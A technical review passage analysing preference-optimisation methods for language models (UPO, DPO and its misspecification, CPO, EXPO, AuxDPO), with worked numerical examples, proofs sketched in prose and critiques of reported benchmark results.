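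Badrinath and colleagues chose the forward version to avoid both sampling and importance weights. An importance weight corrects for the dataset's answers having come from a different model. It is the policy's probability for the whole answer divided by the reference model's, which makes it a product of one ratio per token. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Methods that use such weights need to clip them, and two still produced occasional numerical failures in the experiments. UPO's weight depends only on the auxiliary reward, so it doesn't grow with the answer's length.

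The auxiliary reward gave 95% of its weight to safety, as scored by a public toxicity classifier, and 5% to a reading-level formula. The classifier gave UPO and MODPO outside information that plain DPO didn't have. The main version of UPO builds on KTO, a preference method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. The table gives averages over five Llama and Pythia models. The first column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred one. Violations are measured on the most unsafe tenth of prompts, as the share of safety checks in which the policy's answer was less safe than the dataset's.

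| Method | GPT-4 win rate | Violations | Readability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |

UPO also worked with DPO as its base. On Llama 13B, it raised DPO's win rate from 36.1% to 45.1% and cut violations from 50.2% to 27.0%. The classifier that supplied the reward also measured the violations, so part of the safety gain could reflect a closer fit to the classifier's quirks. The added term took at most 0.4% of the training time.

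It is also unclear how much the auxiliary reward contributed. In the published code, the weight is exp(0.5 · A) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the weights of two answers to the same prompt differ by a factor of at most 1.65. Most weights are nearly equal because fewer than 5% of the training answers counted as unsafe. The term is then close to plain fine-tuning on both preferred and rejected answers, which could account for much of the lead over DPO and KTO, whose Pythia models tended to ramble. UPO's readability is indeed almost the same as the fine-tuned model's. On Llama 13B, raising the share of the reward given to reading level from 5% to 100% moved the readability score only from 0.51 to about 0.52. The drop in violations below the fine-tuned model's level is better evidence that the reward had an effect. A run with α = 0, which makes all the weights equal, would distinguish the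 effect of the reward from that of plain fine-tuning.

The experiment's choice of models and methods also dates it. Badrinath and colleagues used older models because newer ones already had safety training. They left out methods that sample from the policy because 15,000 training steps would have taken almost a month on eight GPUs. Developers with larger clusters now do such sampling routinely.

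## Where the policy's own reward cannot match the true one

The formulas for the best implicit margin in the previous sections assume that training can set the margin for each pair of answers independently. A real policy uses the same parameters for all pairs, so changing one margin changes others too. If no setting of the parameters produces all the right margins at once, DPO produces a compromise, which can leave the policy worse than it was before training. This is the strongest theoretical argument for adding another term to the DPO loss.

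### A projection weighted by the data

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the compromise geometrically. The true rewards of all answers to all prompts are the coordinates of a single point, and the implicit rewards for each setting of the policy's parameters give another point. If the policy could represent any distribution, one of these points would match the true reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. But a model with d parameters reaches only a surface of at most d dimensions, and even when d is in the billions, it is tiny compared with the number of possible prompts and answers.

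They proved that DPO finds the point on this surface that minimises

Σ n · KL(p_true ‖ p_policy),

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers and n is the number of times the data compare a pair. The two probabilities are the judges' chance of choosing the first answer and the chance implied by the policy, σ(m). The proof is short, because the average DPO loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus an amount that the policy can't change.

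If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can reach zero, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, some errors must remain, and the counts determine which ones.

### Three answers and one parameter

In their example, a single prompt has three answers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Since a₂ is the best answer, θ should become negative.

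Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The published results correspond to β = 1, which gives the following margins.

| Pair | True reward gap | Judges choose the first | Implicit margin | θ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₃ | 1 | 73% | θ | 1 |
| a₂ and a₁ | 1 | 73% | −2θ | −0.5 |
| a₂ and a₃ | 2 | 88% | −θ | −2 |

No single θ fits all three pairs. The first pair requires a positive θ, because this policy can raise a₁ above a₃ only by lowering a₂ below both.

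If the data contain 50 comparisons of a₁ with a₃ and five of each other pair, DPO settles at θ = 0.40, with probabilities of 47, 21 and 32% for a₁, a₂ and a₃. The second-best answer, a₁, becomes the most likely and the best, a₂, the least likely, although judges usually prefer a₂ to either alternative. The average reward falls to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, θ is −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17.

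IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalises making preferred answers less likely, also fail on the unbalanced data. Both end with an average reward of 0.969.

More data with the same mix of pairs would not help. Multiplying all the counts by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 1,000 at every θ, so the minimum stays where it is. The example already uses the judges' exact choice probabilities, so it has no sampling noise for extra data to remove. The minimum depends only on the proportions of the three pairs. If the other two pairs are equally common, the minimising θ is positive once comparisons of a₁ with a₃ make up more than about 65% of the data.

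Better scores for the same pairs would not help either. If a perfect reward model supplied the true reward gaps and the policy matched them with the squared loss (m − Δ)², the best θ on the unbalanced data would again be 0.40. RLHF with the same rewards and one-parameter policy would reach a θ of about −1 and an average reward of about 1.42, because it weights answers by how often the policy gives them. An auxiliary term can repair DPO on a fixed set of pairs only if it accounts for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. AuxDPO tries to do this with trainable corrections.

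The damage also depends on β, since these data fix the product βθ at 0.40. At the common setting of β = 0.1, θ is 4, and the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 0.03%. The average reward is then 0.98, compared with 1.97 on balanced data. At β = 10, the policy barely changes and the average reward is 0.99. The general theory relies on a straight-line approximation of the surface that is accurate only for large β, where the policy stays close to its starting point. The example doesn't need it because its implicit rewards lie exactly on a line.

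The example depends on both lopsided data and a limited policy. If both answers in each pair were drawn from the uniform starting policy, the counts would be equal and DPO would improve. Many real datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain answers from other models, so their mix of comparisons may not match what the policy being trained would produce.

How often this happens in large models is an open question. The dimension argument makes an exact match with the true reward unlikely, but it doesn't show how far away the nearest representable reward lies. Fisch and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the policy is flexible enough to fit every training pair, to derive their result about rejected answers losing all probability. A large model could come close to fitting every pair in a set of tens of thousands and still be limited in how it generalises to other answers. In the slides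 for their ICLR 2026 talk, Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the policy DPO finds need not come with any guarantees.

### When the reward model is limited too

A separate reward model also has a fixed set of parameters. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared RLHF and DPO when the reward model, the policy, or both are too limited. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

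| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best policy available, DPO may not | Either method can do better |

Their example of a limited policy is equivalent to the one-parameter policy above, with rewards of 1 for two good answers and 0 for a bad one. Judges split evenly between the good answers and prefer both to the bad one by the same margin. By symmetry, DPO stays at θ = 0 for every β, so the bad answer keeps its probability of one third. RLHF with β = 0.1 moves θ to about 10 or −10, which nearly eliminates the bad answer and one of the good ones.

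Collecting new pairs from the policy during training doesn't help here. Shi and colleagues proved that DPO can stay at the same point even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this example depends on a symmetrical reward and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas in their own example DPO makes the policy worse.

The opposite case restricts the reward model, which must score the third answer halfway between the other two. The best fit to the comparisons then gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the starting policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy still learns the optimum.

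If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, RLHF and DPO give the same result, except that RLHF does the projection in the reward model instead of the policy. If either the reward model or the implicit reward can express more than the other, but neither can express the true reward, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which RLHF does better even though its reward model can express only some of the rewards that the implicit reward can.

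Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size, because it has the harder task. A reward model only has to score finished answers. The policy has to express the same reward through its choice of every token, and the right adjustment to a token depends on what the reference model would write next. For a token that doesn't end the answer, the quantity to learn is

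q(token) = β log( average of exp(q(next token)/β) ),

where the average runs over the reference model's possible next tokens. For the last token, q is the reward of the whole answer.

Suppose a token can lead to two endings, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. If the reference model picks the good ending half the time, q is 0.93, but if it picks that ending 1% of the time, q is 0.54. The policy therefore has to learn different values even though the rewards are the same.

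The same difference could make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, reward learning restricted to k features has an error of order (k log d)/n. No DPO estimator can do better than order d/n, because the reference model's behaviour makes all the other features relevant.

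The practical gain may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a good reward model needed 4.2 to 7.5% of the available features. With 4,096 features, that makes k · log d 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d, ignoring constants. Finding the best k features exactly is infeasible at that size. The practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, and its proven error is of order √(k · log d/n). This is no lower than DPO's limit in the range of n where that limit is proved, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the method developers could use.

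Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) followed the predicted pattern. Shi and colleagues used a public harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but used a reward model with only its last block and output layer trainable, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when both the policy and the reward model were restricted, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

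For larger models, Shi and colleagues rely on other groups' results, such as PPO beating DPO on Tülu 2 when the reward model is good. These results agree with the theory but were not designed to test it. A better reward model may also have been trained on more data, which would put PPO ahead of DPO even if there were no limit on what the policy can represent.

### A condition on the reference model

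A policy with unlimited capacity can still rank a pair incorrectly after ideal RLHF training, if its reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, built their critique of DPO on this fact. Let δ be a policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The RLHF optimum satisfies

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

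where Δr is the true reward gap. The optimal policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability only if δ_ref > −Δr/β. With log-probabilities of −40 and −38 under the reference model, δ_ref is −2. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 raises δ only to −1, so the optimal policy still favours the rejected answer.

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if this condition holds for every pair, but their proof uses varying labels for one direction and a fixed label for the other. If labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the best DPO margin is Δr and DPO reaches δ*, whether δ* is positive or negative. If every pair has one fixed label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO departs from RLHF even when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's central substitution works regardless of the sign of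 δ*.

A weaker version of the criticism is correct. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so its loss can be low while the policy still ranks a pair incorrectly. For example, let δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If δ is −30 under the reference model and training raises it to −5, the implicit margin at β = 0.1 is 2.5 and the loss is only 0.08, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the preferred one.

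For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of training pairs violated the condition. δ_ref had a standard deviation of 47, while Δr/β averaged 0.20. At β = 0.1, the average reward gap is therefore 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model judges would choose the better answer 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are therefore probably on a different scale from the one the Bradley-Terry model uses, and rescaling them would change the violation rate. Differences in length also affect δ_ref, since longer answers usually have lower total probabilities.

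Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average δ to the RLHF objective, where γ sets the strength of the addition. From this they derive the loss

−log σ( m − γ · [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is an offset with a minus sign, computed from the reference model, so it needs no learned score.

The new objective has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the probability of a rejected answer approaches zero. The formula that Yang and colleagues treat as the optimum is therefore at best a stationary point. The printed margin is also very large for whole answers, about 7 × 10^16 with the log-probabilities above and γ = 0.25, the setting in their experiments. Every pair would then keep its full gradient weight throughout training, so a working implementation presumably scales the probabilities differently.

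A second version, E-CPOC, requires δ to be at least γ on every pair. Its offset is a smoothed form of

−β · max(0, γ − δ_ref − Δr/β).

Here a reward model could provide the auxiliary signal by estimating Δr. With δ_ref = −2, γ = 1, β = 0.1 and Δr = 0.1, the offset is −0.2 and the best policy has δ = 1, as required. To avoid needing a reward model, Yang and colleagues set Δr to zero in the offset, which gives the largest correction any pair could need. In the example, this changes the offset to −0.3 and raises δ to 2. They leave experiments with E-CPOC to future work.

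CPO did slightly better than DPO in ordinary use. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. The differences were larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from part of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs with the correct labels.

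| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These results support using a margin when the reference model is poor, but they don't confirm the explanation. In another test, Yang and colleagues removed the supposed cause by raising every negative δ_ref to zero before applying the DPO loss. That version reached a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. CPO may instead do better because its larger gradient weights move the policy further from its starting point. A DPO run with a lower β would help separate the two effects.

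### Objectives without an implicit reward

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, propose abandoning the implicit reward instead of correcting it. Their main objection applies when the reference model is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under mild assumptions about the data, they prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, can't improve performance on the second group without reducing it on the first.

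The implicit reward margin between two responses is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, however good that model is. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and the reference model already gives A and B probabilities of 75% and 25%. A margin of zero implies a 50% preference for A, so the DPO loss pushes the policy further towards A. With β = 1, the odds of A rise from 3:1 to 9:1. With β = 0.1, they rise to 177,147:1.

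Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want the policy's probabilities to match the share of judges who prefer each response. RLHF maximises reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model, and with the true reward it would produce the same odds as DPO. The theorem is therefore an objection to the RLHF objective as well, and it applies even to a policy that can represent any distribution.

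Their method, EXPO, compares probabilities directly. Let p_θ be the policy's probability of the preferred answer divided by the sum of its probabilities for both answers, and let p_ref be the same quantity for the reference model. Hu and colleagues propose two losses:

- The compositional loss is −log p_θ + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The first term fits the judges' choices, and the second keeps the policy likely to give the reference model's answers.
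- The regression loss is (p_θ − [λ · p_ref + 1 − λ])². With varying labels, its target is a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the judges'.

In the example with A and B, both losses leave the policy at 75% for every λ. The same difference appears when the policy can assign any probabilities to three answers. With ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and very weak regularisation, EXPO converged to the ideal probabilities, while DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the first answer.

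However, EXPO doesn't solve the problem of limited parameters. The term −log p_θ is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference model. In the three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues, where the reference model is uniform, this term gives the same θ of 0.40 on the unbalanced data. The KL term pulls θ towards zero, which reduces the damage but never makes θ negative.

Long answers are also a problem for the regression loss. If the preferred answer's log-probability is 20 lower than the rejected one's, p_θ is about 2 × 10^−9 and the gradient almost vanishes. Since Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 47 for this difference, many pairs would hardly affect training unless the implementation normalises the probabilities by length.

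Hu and colleagues nevertheless report higher win rates than DPO and IPO with both losses. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on film reviews, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred ones in the data. All the methods learned from the same preference pairs without an auxiliary model, so extra information can't explain the gain. The tests don't show whether the gain came from preserving good behaviour, because in real data nobody knows which prompts the reference model already handled ideally.

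## AuxDPO: correction terms trained together with the policy

If the policy can't represent the true reward, a correction could make up the difference during training. AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives every answer in the training data its own number δ and adds it to the implicit reward. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l),

and the optimiser adjusts the δ's together with the policy's parameters θ. After training, only the policy is of use. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, an early talk on the work, presented this extra term as a way to relieve some, if not all, of DPO's failures.

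### Why the correction can't be free

The loss depends only on the sum of the policy's margin and the correction. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the loss is lowest when this sum is 1.10. Training can reach that sum with a margin of 1.10 and no correction, a margin of 0 and a correction of 1.10, or a margin of −5 and a correction of 6.10. The loss is the same in all three cases, but the policy has learned the preference in the first, nothing in the second and the opposite preference in the third.

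θ is not identifiable. More labels on the pair don't help, because each one is equally compatible with all three combinations. The result depends on how the optimiser divides the fit between the margin and the correction. The loss has the same slope in both, so if the δ's have a high learning rate, they can fit the labels before the policy has changed much.

Scientists who fit computer simulations to measurements have the same problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) model a measurement as the simulation's output for some parameters θ, plus a "discrepancy" function for the simulation's errors, plus noise. A flexible discrepancy can cancel almost any change in θ. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), assumptions about the discrepancy can affect the estimate of θ however much data scientists collect.

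In *Orthogonal calibration via posterior projections with applications to the Schwarzschild model*, Chakraborty, Walsh and colleagues (2024) applied one remedy to a simulation that astronomers use to weigh black holes. They define the right θ as the one with the smallest squared error. At that θ, the remaining error is orthogonal to the simulation's gradients, so no small change in θ would reduce it. They therefore allow only discrepancies that are orthogonal to those gradients. AuxDPO imposes nearly the same condition, with the implicit reward in place of the simulation.

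Correction terms for mislabelled data need a different condition. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, gave every training example its own shift inside the sigmoid and penalised the shifts' absolute values, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. As in AuxDPO, the shifts are not used after training. In a simulation with 30% of one class mislabelled, they raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%, and with clean labels they made almost no difference. On a set of tumour and normal tissue samples, all seven non-zero shifts belonged to samples that biologists had reason to suspect. The penalty suits mislabelled data because most labels are right. AuxDPO can't assume that most corrections are zero, because a policy with too few parameters may be slightly wrong about every answer.

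### Corrections that leave the RLHF solution unchanged

Gopalan and colleagues instead allow any correction that would make no difference to RLHF. They again use the straight-line approximation for large β to find these corrections.

Let v(x, y) be the gradient of log π_ref(y|x) with respect to the policy's parameters. It describes how a small change in each parameter changes the log-probability of answer y. If training changes the parameters by Δθ, the implicit reward of y is about β · v(x, y) · Δθ.

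RLHF weighs the gain in average reward against the KL penalty. For a small Δθ, the gain is about

Δθ · Σ ρ(x) · π_ref(y|x) · v(x, y) · r(x, y),

where ρ(x) is the frequency of prompt x and the sum runs over all prompts and answers. The KL divergence is about ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of v vᵀ over the reference model's answers. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

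β · F · Δθ = Σ ρ(x) · π_ref(y|x) · v(x, y) · r(x, y).

The solution is a natural policy gradient step, a standard reinforcement learning update that accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities.

The reward enters this equation only through the sum on the right. If A is the matrix with one column ρ(x) · π_ref(y|x) · v(x, y) for each prompt and answer, the sum is A r. Adding any δ from the null space of A, where A δ = 0, to the reward therefore leaves the solution unchanged. In their conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues draw sets of rewards that share a solution as parallel lines, and AuxDPO's corrections move the reward along those lines.

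The null space always includes reward changes that add the same amount to every answer to a prompt, since the answers' probabilities must still add up to 1. DPO already relies on this when Z(x) cancels. The null space contains nothing else if the policy can represent any distribution, but it is much larger if the policy has fewer parameters than there are possible answers. It then contains exactly the part of the true reward that the policy can't express near its starting point.

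Splitting the reward into an implicit reward and a correction is the same as splitting data into a regression line and its residuals. The implicit reward is the fitted line and the correction is the residual. The condition A δ = 0 means that the residual is uncorrelated with any effect of a small parameter change, which makes the split unique. The fit weights each answer by how often the reference model gives it, whereas DPO's fit depends on how often each pair of answers is compared in the data.

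AuxDPO minimises its loss over θ and δ under this condition. Together they can represent any reward function, so with unlimited data they match the judges' choices on every pair and θ reaches the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues prove this up to an error that shrinks as β grows. The result means little unless the error is measured in rewards. A large β also brings the RLHF solution closer to the reference model, so even an untrained policy would have a small error if it were measured in θ.

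### The three-answer example, solved

In the example from the previous section, the answers a₁, a₂ and a₃ have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, and all three answers are equally likely. The condition A δ = 0 is then simply δ₁ = δ₂. With β = 1, the true reward splits into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

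The first part is the implicit reward of the policy with θ = −0.5, and the second is the correction. Together they match every pair.

| Pair | True reward gap | Policy's margin | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₃ | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| a₂ and a₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ and a₃ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With AuxDPO, the comparisons of a₁ with a₃ no longer pull the policy in the wrong direction, as they did with DPO, because the correction makes up the difference. The best answer, a₂, reaches a probability of 51%, and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.199. AuxDPO gives the same result with the unbalanced and the balanced data, whereas DPO improved the policy only with the balanced data.

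However, the data must link all three answers. If they contained only comparisons between a₁ and a₃, θ plus the correction would only have to equal 1, and the original problem would return.

The target is also only local. At β = 1, full RLHF would move θ to about −1, twice as far as AuxDPO. The two nearly agree at β = 10, where full RLHF gives −0.053 and AuxDPO −0.050, but at the common setting of β = 0.1 they give −20 and −5. The limitation is clearer with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, which differ from 1, 2 and 0 only by a permitted correction. AuxDPO therefore gives θ = −0.5 again at β = 1, although a₃ is now by far the best answer. Full RLHF would stop at about −0.16, because moving further from zero would make a₃ less likely.

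The results also depend on the reference model. If θ starts at 2, the reference model gives a₁ 87% and the best answer, a₂, only 1.6%. DPO on balanced data then lowers the average reward from 0.90 to 0.87, so balanced data alone don't make DPO safe. By the formula above, AuxDPO would move θ to 2.44 and raise the average reward to 0.93, but it would make a₁ more common and cut a₂ to 0.7%, whereas DPO would raise a₂ to 3.5%. AuxDPO follows the local RLHF step here, which tends to move towards the nearest good answer instead of the best one.

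### From every possible answer to a training set

The theory has one correction for every possible answer to every prompt. A program can store corrections only for the 2n answers in n training pairs, so the practical loss replaces the exact condition with a penalty,

λ · ‖ (1/2n) · Σ (δ_w · v_w + δ_l · v_l) ‖²,

where the sum runs over the training pairs and λ sets the penalty's strength. The average over training answers stands in for an average over the reference model's own answers. When other models wrote the training answers, as in UltraFeedback, it estimates a different quantity.

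The change in scale causes a more serious problem. The condition A δ = 0 gives one equation for each trainable parameter. In the theory, the unknowns are all possible answers, which far outnumber the parameters, so there are many solutions. In practice, there are far fewer unknowns than equations. The version of UltraFeedback that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 pairs, hence 680,000 corrections, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters. The only solution is then generally δ = 0, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues cite the small number of corrections relative to parameters as evidence that the method adds little to train, but it is also why the null space of A generally contains only zero.

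For policies with few trainable parameters, the AuxDPO paper proposes computing the null space exactly and building all the δ's from a shared set of coefficients. This applies to fewer cases than one might expect. Even LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, adds tens of thousands of parameters when applied to a single layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, while a training set of 80% of RewardBench 2 has only about 3,000 answers.

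For large models, the code applies the penalty to one batch at a time. It maximises

Σ log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l) − λ_null · ‖A_B δ_B‖² + λ_amp · ‖δ_B‖²,

where B stands for the batch and the columns of A_B are the gradients v of its answers. The last term favours non-zero corrections, and Gopalan and colleagues include it to avoid the solution δ = 0. A cap keeps every δ between −1 and 1. They set λ_null to 1 and λ_amp to 0.01, so the last term outweighs the penalty only where the length of A_B δ_B is less than a tenth of the length of δ_B.

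A batch of four pairs has eight gradients in a space of billions of dimensions, so they almost never cancel exactly. The penalty therefore shrinks the corrections, by an amount that depends on how similar the gradients are. Suppose the two answers in a pair have gradients of equal length and get corrections of +a and −a. The penalty is proportional to 2a² if the gradients' cosine similarity is 0, but only 0.2a² if it is 0.9. The corrections can thus be largest on pairs whose answers are hard to separate by changing the policy's parameters, which is a reasonable aim but not the condition in the theorem.

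It is also unclear how much a correction can affect training. In the main formula, β does not multiply the δ's, so the cap limits the offset δ_w − δ_l to 2. In a formula in the appendix, β does multiply them, which would limit the offset to 0.2 at β = 0.1. At the start of training, an offset of 2 weakens a pair's update by about three quarters, and an offset of 0.2 weakens it by a tenth.

### When can the corrections affect the policy?

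The order of the updates raises a more basic doubt about whether learning the δs affects the policy. The settings for the 8-billion-parameter model specify a single pass over the data. In the batch version, each δ belongs to one training answer and enters the loss only in the step that uses its pair. In that step, the optimiser computes the policy's gradient with the δ's starting value and then updates the δ, but no later step uses the updated value.

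If the δ's start at zero, the policy gets essentially the same updates as in DPO. Gopalan and colleagues ask for non-zero corrections, perhaps through a small minimum size, but a value set before the optimiser has seen a pair reflects nothing learned from that pair's label. Learned corrections can affect the policy only if training returns to the same pairs, takes several steps on each batch, or uses the shared coefficients of the exact method. So either the code differs from the printed description or the reported gains have another cause.

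With several passes, the corrections would matter, but mostly by making the offset positive, which reduces how much the policy learns from each pair. Each pair in a typical dataset has one label, so training keeps raising δ_w and lowering δ_l until the penalty or the cap stops it. Most training answers also appear in only one pair, so the data lack the links that made the three-answer example solvable. The penalty, the cap and the learning rates would determine how much of each preference the policy learns.

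The theorem assumes unlimited data, a large β, an exact condition over all possible answers and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't cover the batch version of AuxDPO that Gopalan and colleagues used for large models.

### Preferences that no correction can fit

The last of those assumptions limits even the ideal version. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study preferences that no assignment of scores to answers can reproduce. Suppose judges choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 for each pair. A must then score 2 more than C, which implies that judges choose A over C 88% of the time. If the real figure is also 73%, no scores fit all three pairs, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent.

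Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch by adding up the log-odds around such triangles. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They show that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to this mismatch. AuxDPO, which Gopalan and colleagues designed to address the limits of the policy, can't remove it either, because adding a δ to an answer's score still leaves each answer with a single score.

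Their analysis also shows why a low AuxDPO loss doesn't guarantee an accurate policy. They prove that if a predictor of the judges' choices has a loss slightly above that of the best possible predictor, its accuracy is lower by at most √(2 · excess loss). An excess of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of at most about 14 percentage points. AuxDPO computes its loss from the policy and the corrections together, so the bound applies to their combined predictions. Users get only the policy, which could be much less accurate.

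### Results on ranking answers

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They used RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. They turned exam questions into preference pairs by taking the correct option as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

For the in-domain tests, the models were trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the rest; for the out-of-domain tests, they were trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO trains its correction terms on the same preference pairs as the policy, with no separate reward model or extra labels, so outside information can't explain its advantage.

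In most of these tests, the policy scores existing answers without writing any itself, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the model before preference training. It also includes a test on Anthropic's HH dialogues (HH-RLHF), with about 160,000 comparisons.

| Model and benchmark | In domain, DPO | In domain, AuxDPO | Out of domain, DPO | Out of domain, AuxDPO |
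|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HH-RLHF | 17.92 | 25.01 | −1.19 | 13.06 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

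AuxDPO beat DPO in all 14 comparisons. Its lead was largest on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback, where DPO made the Qwen model worse and AuxDPO improved it. The older variants IPO and DPOP usually scored between DPO and AuxDPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, scoring 14.58 on the out-of-domain MMLU-Pro test of Llama 3.2 1B. IPO was also close behind AuxDPO on the in-domain HH-RLHF test, with 23.70.

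These are relative changes, so the gaps look larger than they would in percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, the figures for DPO, AuxDPO and DPOP are all multiples of 1/49. This would follow if the original model ranked 49% of the pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, and all accuracies were rounded to whole percentages. DPO would then have reached 77% in domain and 53% out of domain, and AuxDPO 80% and 56%.

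A 3-point lead is still meaningful if it holds across models, but the in-domain RewardBench 2 tests had about 370 prompts, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points.

Ranking given answers is also a limited test of a language model, because a policy can rank a pair correctly while giving both answers a tiny probability and generating something else. Wills and colleagues describe a similar limit of their own measure, which counts how often training shifts the odds towards the preferred answer. They note that likelihood displacement can occur even when the odds shift this way, so high accuracy doesn't establish that the generated answers are better.

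### Does the penalty explain the gain?

Varying the penalty gives some evidence about the cause. The figures below are for Llama 3.2 1B on in-domain MMLU-Pro, where DPO gained 39.58%.

| Penalty strength λ | AuxDPO's gain over the original model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44.62% |
| 1 | 45.83% |
| 0.1 | 42.21% |
| 0.01 | 39.27% |

With the weakest penalty, the advantage over DPO disappears. This fits the identifiability problem, because almost unpenalised corrections can account for the labels on their own. At λ = 10 most of the gain remains, which is harder to explain, because a strong penalty should push the corrections towards zero and the result towards DPO's. Perhaps 10 isn't strong enough to do this, or part of the gain doesn't come from the corrections. The reported results all use λ = 1, the value with the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, so they may be slightly inflated.

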